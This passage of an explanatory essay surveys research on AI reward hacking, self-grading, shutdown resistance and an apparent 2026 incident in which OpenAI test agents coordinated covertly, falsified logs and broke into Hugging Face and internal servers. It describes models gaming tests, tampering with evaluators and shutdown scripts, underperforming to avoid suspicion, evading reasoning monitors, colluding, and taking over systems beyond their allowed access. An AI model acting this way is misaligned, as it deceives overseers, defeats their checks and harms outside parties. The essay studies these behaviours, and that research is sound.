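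It is also doubtful that the model learned the intended desire. When its score wasn't guaranteed, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests. A model that only wanted a good score would have had no need to, since an honest answer would have earned full marks. The model may instead have learned to cheat on one kind of prompt and not on another. That could still be useful, but it wouldn't show that developers can give an AI a desire and then satisfy it.

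### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, don't expect a superintelligence to stop at so little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

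This worry applies even to an AI whose wants are mostly modest, because a single open-ended want gives it a use for any resources the others leave over. Suppose training leaves an AI with 100 separate wants, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended. If the chances are independent, the probability that every want has a limit is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Real wants would probably not be independent, since the same training produces them all, so the true figure could be much higher. But finding one want that takes few resources to satisfy is only weak evidence about the rest.

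Soares had earlier worked on a mathematical version of the point about resources in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). The paper divides the universe into regions and considers an agent that doesn't care what happens in one of them, such as the region where people live. Suppose taking resources from there yields at least as much as it uses up, as a solar panel eventually produces the energy needed to make it. Then taking them never leaves the agent worse off, and leaves it better off if they help with something it wants elsewhere, so its indifference to people doesn't protect them.

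The result is weaker for an agent that has enough. If extra resources wouldn't help it, taking them and leaving them alone are equally good, and the model doesn't determine which it will do, as with the threshold agent. To be safe, the agent would have to prefer leaving people's resources alone, and limiting what it wants doesn't give it that preference.

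## Specification gaming and reward hacking in AI systems

For years, developers have trained AI systems on imperfect scores, and many of those systems have found ways to score well without doing the job. Nobody has yet built a system that could turn a continent into paperclips or stop everyone else from interfering with its perfect score.

People game specifications too. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Most people now know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a factory that uses more electricity is probably making more paperclips, so its electricity bill is a fair guide to output. But if the owners pay the manager according to the bill, he can earn more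 by leaving the heaters on all night.

### A boat, a block and a robotic hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming in AI. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. They assumed that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race quickly. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

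The boat found an easier way to score, as Bach's joke would suggest, but it kept circling instead of stopping, because another lap always brought more points.

By 2020 researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. In another experiment, people judged from a video whether a robotic hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

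The same ingenuity is welcome when the score measures what the designers want. Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better learning algorithm may also find a loophole that a worse one would miss, so designers need to specify tasks more carefully as algorithms improve.

### Models that know what the user wants

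The CoastRunners agent had no idea what a race was, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating, but recent language models can know when they are. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that such models reward hacked on difficult programming and AI research tasks.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already worked out the right answer to check o3's against. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for that answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time the work properly, which made the program seem almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 redefined the test for equality so that any answer would match the correct one. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that always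 reported success.

How often o3 hacked its reward depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it occurred in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 was connected to them by different software. METR's detection methods missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

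When METR showed o3 one of o3's own plans to cheat and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Telling o3 beforehand not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Even when METR said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR acknowledges that this scenario was contrived and that o3 might have behaved differently if the stakes had seemed real. On other tasks, o3 reliably classified its hacks as what the user wanted.

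In a simpler experiment in 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tampered with the stored position to give themselves a winning one. Older models such as GPT-4o tried this only after the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points out that this was a single toy setting. The models were also told only to win, which could reasonably be taken to mean that the usual rules of chess didn't apply.

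### Three things to exploit

These systems exploited different weaknesses, which call for different remedies.

| What the system exploited | Examples | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A poor measure | The boat circles for points; the arm turns the block over | A better description of the task |
| The measuring device | o3 replaces its evaluator; a model edits the chess position | A scorer the system can't reach |
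| The evaluator's belief | The robotic hand hovers in front of the camera | An evaluator who can see more |

A single hack can belong in two rows. In the graphics task, o3 copied the answer, exploiting a measure that couldn't distinguish copied answers from calculated ones, and also tampered with the measuring device by interfering with the timing.

Bach's joke is about the middle row. In the top row, the system still has to change something in the world, since the red block does end up upside down. A far more capable system with a poor measure could therefore need a great deal of matter, as the maker of 20-nanometre paperclips did. In the bottom row, the system has to keep deceiving a person for as long as that person's opinion counts.

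Language models also exploit evaluators' beliefs. In one of eight tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers checked whether it left out the link more often after talking to angry customers than friendly ones. In another test, the model sorted a user's emails, one of which suggested replacing the user's AI email assistant with a better one. The researchers compared how often the model hid this email with how often it hid a similar one about a different assistant. Every frontier model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

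*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a stranger example from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple habit of raising the score does not easily explain why the model accepted a lower one to avoid being caught.

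### A model that marks its own work

Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026) reports the most direct experiment on wireheading in language models, in which a model controls its own reward. The paper first proves that an ideal agent able to give itself the maximum reward would always do so, as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner did with the delusion box.

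Africa and Ting then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. The last two used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over the reward.

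The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer whether an answer is right. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right.

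These results show that training will favour high self-grades if they produce reward, but not that either model wanted reward or understood where it came from. A grade of 1 earned the most reward, so training could have reinforced it, as Turner's argument suggests, even in a system that didn't know what a grade was. The models also couldn't stop after learning to give themselves high grades, because each new round required another answer and another grade.

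### What else training teaches

Models that have had more reinforcement learning tend to cheat more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each a model and a later version with extra reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later version gamed its task more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings but 43 per cent in the others, and much of the training had been on mathematics and code.

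The researchers couldn't tell how much of this came from cheating that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning that such training produces. Some of the earlier models were also too weak to cheat at the harder tasks. Letting a model reason longer before answering made it slightly more likely to cheat overall, although every model had at least one setting where the opposite happened.

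In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations that had little to do with passing tests. It sabotaged code and research meant to keep AI safe, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning privately about other goals. Inoculation prompting greatly weakened the link between the cheating and the other misbehaviour.

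The study is evidence of what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not of how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks. It is also some evidence against the idea that a hackable reward makes a system harmless. Pursuing only a high score would not obviously lead a model to sabotage safety research when nobody was scoring it. One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for acts it identifies as cheating comes to behave like the sort of character who cheats, even when no score is involved.

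### Rates in 2026

Interest in measuring reward hacking grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan published some of the newest figures in December. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the models tested, at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports far higher rates for other companies' models, including 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

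Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour greatly, at least in the forms that evaluators can test for. But agents may have many chances to cheat in a day, so Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero. If each chance were independent, an agent that cheated 0.8 per cent of the time would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the figure would be over 98 per cent.

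Low cheating rates are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises an honesty test could pass it without being honest elsewhere, though these findings don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats more than Gray Swan found.

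Earlier in the year, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In its trial submissions, the model hid code that exposed information about a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made it almost impossible to say how capable the model was. METR measures capability partly by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, but over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, which is far beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

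Results for a single model can vary just as widely from one test to another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) places optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicates the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 took them in 76.1 per cent of runs, the highest rate of seven models, while Kimi K2.5 had the lowest at 20.8 per cent. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports hacking rates for Opus 4.6 of 45 per cent on impossible programming problems and 24 per cent on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen.

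Warnings against cheating have inconsistent effects. They reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate on the programming problems from 37.5 to 20 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rate on the computer tasks rose from 24 to 31.6 per cent. *BAITBENCH* found no reliable benefit from warnings. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, forbidding the exact trick almost eliminated cheating in a sales task but reduced it much less in programming.

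*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, advises against pooling rates from different tests. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning, 13.9 per cent, or about 23 times as often. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, a close relative of R1-Zero, they found an increase of only 56 per cent. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but the size of the increase differs greatly between them.

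### Habit or aim?

A system that cheats might have a high score as its goal, or it might have learned to cheat without having that goal. METR points out that models get no reward for their scores in its evaluations. They may cheat there because the tasks resemble training tasks on which cheating was rewarded.

Some models search for answers that aren't there. METR saw o3 write code to read the solutions to a programming contest when nobody had supplied any. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied this systematically by giving coding models difficult bugs to fix in large open-source projects, after removing every later version of the code that might contain the fix and blocking internet access. Nearly every model still searched for a leaked answer, usually after honest work had stalled. They searched the project's recorded history first, then its storage for deleted material, and some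 went on to search the rest of the computer.

Gui calls searching the disk for the fix a learned shortcut, acquired in training environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible, but a model whose goal was to pass might do the same. The search takes a few seconds, so even a small chance of finding the fix makes it worthwhile when the model has no other approach left to try. Both explanations fit the finding that models searched more on hard problems.

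To separate habit from aim, researchers need to change what a model believes will score well and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

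The researchers' measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty

The gap was 78 percentage points (87 − 9) for a version from late in training and 16 points (40 − 24) for an earlier version. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced similar rates in both copies, and a model that did what its developers wanted would have produced a negative gap.

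Setting the grader against the leaders is essential because in early trials, when the researchers told each model about only one party's preferences, models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please. In a separate test on coding style, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

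This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce more than a blind habit. Højmark and colleagues cite supporting evidence from inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat at from ones that weren't, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The results may not apply to the o3 model that OpenAI released, because the versions tested had no safety training. The researchers tested mainly programming tasks, and a model may try to satisfy graders there but not in conversation. Their definition of reward-seeking also deliberately includes schemers, which behave like other reward-seekers when the grader can observe them.

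### Would it stop afterwards?

None of these cases shows what a system would do after securing a perfect score. After o3 replaced its evaluator, it submitted its work and the run ended. It had no later reward to protect, and nobody was threatening to restore the evaluator. The run would have ended the same way whether o3 was satisfied, had finished a familiar routine, or would have defended its score if it could.

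An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving the system time to act after it has received its score. The table shows what three simple kinds of system should do if they understand their situation.

| What drives the system | The grader starts to reward something else | A perfect score is guaranteed | Someone will reset the score after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of cheating | Cheats as before | Cheats as before | Does nothing about it |
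| A desire for a good score on this task | Changes its behaviour | Stops cheating | Does nothing about it |
| A desire for a high score for as long as possible | Changes its behaviour | Stops cheating if it trusts the guarantee | Tries to prevent the reset |

Højmark and colleagues have tested the first of these situations. The work on spillway motivations tested something like the second, but on a model that had just learned from examples to respond to a guaranteed score. The third matters most to Bach's claim. Testing it would require a long task, a score the system can raise to its maximum early on, and some harmless way to interfere with the reset, all on an isolated computer.

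The reset would have to seem real to the system, since a model that recognised a test might leave the score alone to make a good impression. The researchers would also need a comparison in which someone was about to reset a number unrelated to the score. Some models carry on working when they should stop, so a model that protected both numbers might not be pursuing the score in particular. If a model protected neither, the researchers could ask it to prevent the reset, to find out whether it had been able to.

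## Systems that act outside the task to raise a score

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that were trying to pass a test at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. This suggests that Bach's joke is not a reliable guide, since it implies that a system seeking a high score would find the nearest way to fake one and leave the rest of the world alone.

The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own findings the same day as METR, in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

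### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

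OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July, one agent that had decided its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for the others and asked them for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

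*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat by working out the flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they had got the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag for its task, because they expected this to disqualify it.

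They therefore spent several days trying to make the cheat look honest. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. Others tried to interfere with the scorer or falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though all of these entries looked like small tests of the method.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other attempts at the test, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and the next day agents found a way into the company's servers. Hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent took part. The agents ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections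 of code. Many of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents wanted

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
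| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because METR did not check the classifications carefully, and because an agent looking for old records might have been after the answer, information about the scorer or both. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to improve their chances of passing.

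This complicates the idea that an easy hack keeps a system contained. The agents didn't know that they had an easy hack that would have worked. Unlike an agent that can write to its own counter and see the result, they could not see their scores until they had submitted their work, so they had to act on what they believed about the scorer. They believed it was strict, which gave them a reason to look for information about it wherever that information might be. The search gained them nothing, because a pass was already available.

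In the sample that METR checked, agents often acknowledged that what they or others were doing was not what their developers intended, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the attack either. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

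### Helping other agents to pass

A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Many shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that others could learn. For example, an agent could set a trap that would report to the message board when the scorer ran, to help others find out how the scorer worked. The agent would learn nothing from this, because its run ended when it submitted its work.

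Other agents persuaded one participant to end its run early for such an experiment, although it had a very large budget left. It decided that its chances were already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The agent that had invented these traps, however, chose to protect its own result. Shortly before submitting, it removed a more ambitious trap that it estimated would be useful in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining that result.

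At OpenAI, hundreds of agents with different tasks helped one another. This weakens one reason for expecting reward-seekers to be less dangerous than schemers, which is that their copies may not work together. OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it. Some agents then learned to communicate through unofficial channels, and training reinforced the habit. Agents can therefore act as a team without first agreeing on a long-term aim.

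OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. This is the closest the incident came to instrumental convergence, since the agents were gathering resources useful for many different tasks. But they cooperated imperfectly. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead.

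All of this evidence warrants caution. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that the model had lied. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation and, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out, limited its scope to little more than the week of the attack. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

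### The research computers

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents returned to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they gained full administrator access to a group of computers that ran the isolated environments where OpenAI tests its models. They also obtained credentials for several other internal services and may have exposed a small part of the company's infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, and METR's investigation did not cover them.

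In one of the test runs that day, the agents ran on a different unreleased model from the one behind most of the earlier attack. They regained administrator access using keys and code that previous agents had left in a shared store. Each agent was working on its own task, and none needed a plan lasting weeks, because they could reuse the access an earlier group had gained. Short tasks therefore offer less protection if agents can leave things behind for later ones.

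OpenAI discovered this activity through a security alert on 19 July. The next day, investigators connected it to the attack on Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to identify the activity. One of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and staff who investigated an alert in June decided they didn't need to stop the test.

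### Was this the paperclip maximiser?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the incident follows the logic of the paperclip story, in which the maximiser does what it was told. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but replies that "that's how misalignment was always going to work".

More broadly, Alexander expects training on task success to give models goals at several levels: to succeed at the present task, to repeat actions that brought success before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. Companies train models this way on coding, hacking and similar work because they want agents that complete long tasks. Early language models mostly imitated people, which led many to dismiss the paperclip story as out of date.

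He wrote before METR's report appeared and assumed the AI was looking for an answer key. METR's findings suggest a different motive but fit the rest of his account fairly well. The agents persisted with tasks they thought impossible, and two-thirds of those in METR's sample had some interest in gaining infrastructure or login details. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that some of these attempts earned reward.

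The economist Daron Acemoglu blames narrow metrics and sees no sign of an uncontrollable superintelligence. ExploitGym's score was narrow, since an agent that correctly reported that its task was impossible would have got nothing. OpenAI says it is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task and stopping. The paperclip story also starts from a narrow metric, so Acemoglu's diagnosis doesn't conflict with Alexander's. The two men differ over how much the incident reveals about more capable systems.

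At the other extreme, a November 2026 lecture by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano presents an argument that starts with reward hacking and ends with an AI takeover. The incident supports the early part of this argument, because agents trying to pass a test looked for ways to deceive its scorer, worked together without permission and took control of other people's computers. It offers much less support for the later part, in which AIs take control from humanity and keep it. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, one of them assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

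The agents' goals also differed from a paperclip maximiser's. Each agent was trying to pass one test, or to help others pass theirs, and extra computing power could not improve on a pass. The agent that had assigned much of the work on the message board was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs it had to attack. When other agents found none, it seemed to stop pursuing those systems. A paperclip maximiser that had broken into a company's servers would have found a use for them whatever they contained.

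### How much the circumstances explain

Alexander gives several reasons to find the incident less alarming. The test was about hacking, which made hacking an obvious approach. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it may have set up the test environment badly. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* also attributes the incident to a failure of safeguards rather than to an imminent AI takeover.

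The subject of the test explains why the agents had the skills to attack a server and why they readily thought of doing so. It explains less well why they chose that target, because the instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one program.

The missing safeguards matter more. After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how readily a model would compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of passing by any means, which would give the model much the same reason to attack whatever its instructions said. The model could still have behaved better because it expected someone to be watching.

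A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If 1 in 20 agents would misbehave without the safeguards, 1 in 2,000 would with them, which is still ten in a group of 20,000. One agent started the main message board, and another found the login details that made the attack possible.

OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This supports the view that the incident was preventable, but it isn't evidence of what the agents would have done if no one had stopped them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex and was one of METR's investigators, suggests in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it might be the last warning shot we get.

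### Controlled tests

The incident happened once, in unusual conditions, and nobody had designed it to test competing explanations. Experiments can test them better, although the systems studied have had much less opportunity to cause harm.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that tests directly for instrumental goals. The paper uses it to compare models trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reach goals, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. Its hypothesis was that models like o1 would pursue more instrumental goals. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself without being asked.

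Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would copy itself, and a system whose goal is money can always try to get more. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 also differed from the other models in its abilities and in how long it reasoned. A model's response to a short test scenario is weak evidence of what it would do with real access to money and computers.

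Palisade Research, which ran the chess experiment, tested self-preservation in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another problem. The model could find and change the program that would carry out the shutdown. Although Palisade instructed the models to allow the shutdown, o3 prevented it in 7 of 100 runs, Codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet prevented it in 3 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, though both had always complied when given the instruction.

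These models had a very modest goal, to solve a few more maths problems, yet some of them disabled a control that stood in the way. That fits Omohundro's argument about self-preservation.

The instructions were ambiguous, however. The models had to finish the problems but also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and nobody had told them which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated the experiment with an added statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about what the user wanted and had shown no sign of a drive to survive.

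Palisade responded with a larger set of experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), which included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, some models did so in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording. Clearer and more emphatic instructions generally reduced it, and language that evoked self-preservation also affected it. Models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though they are supposed to give more authority to this part, which developers write.

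Ambiguity therefore explains a lot of the resistance but probably not all of it. A useful comparison would be to schedule the shutdown for after the last problem. Interfering with the shutdown would then not help a model finish its work, so any interference that remained would suggest that the model was acting to keep itself running.

The agents at OpenAI offer a rough version of that comparison. Some of them ended their own runs, or risked doing so, when they thought it would help others pass. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, but it is what we would expect if staying switched on was mainly a means to a score. Such a system can do real damage outside its task even if it has no goal beyond that task. How far it goes depends on what it thinks it needs to do to pass, and these agents mistakenly thought they needed to get into Hugging Face.
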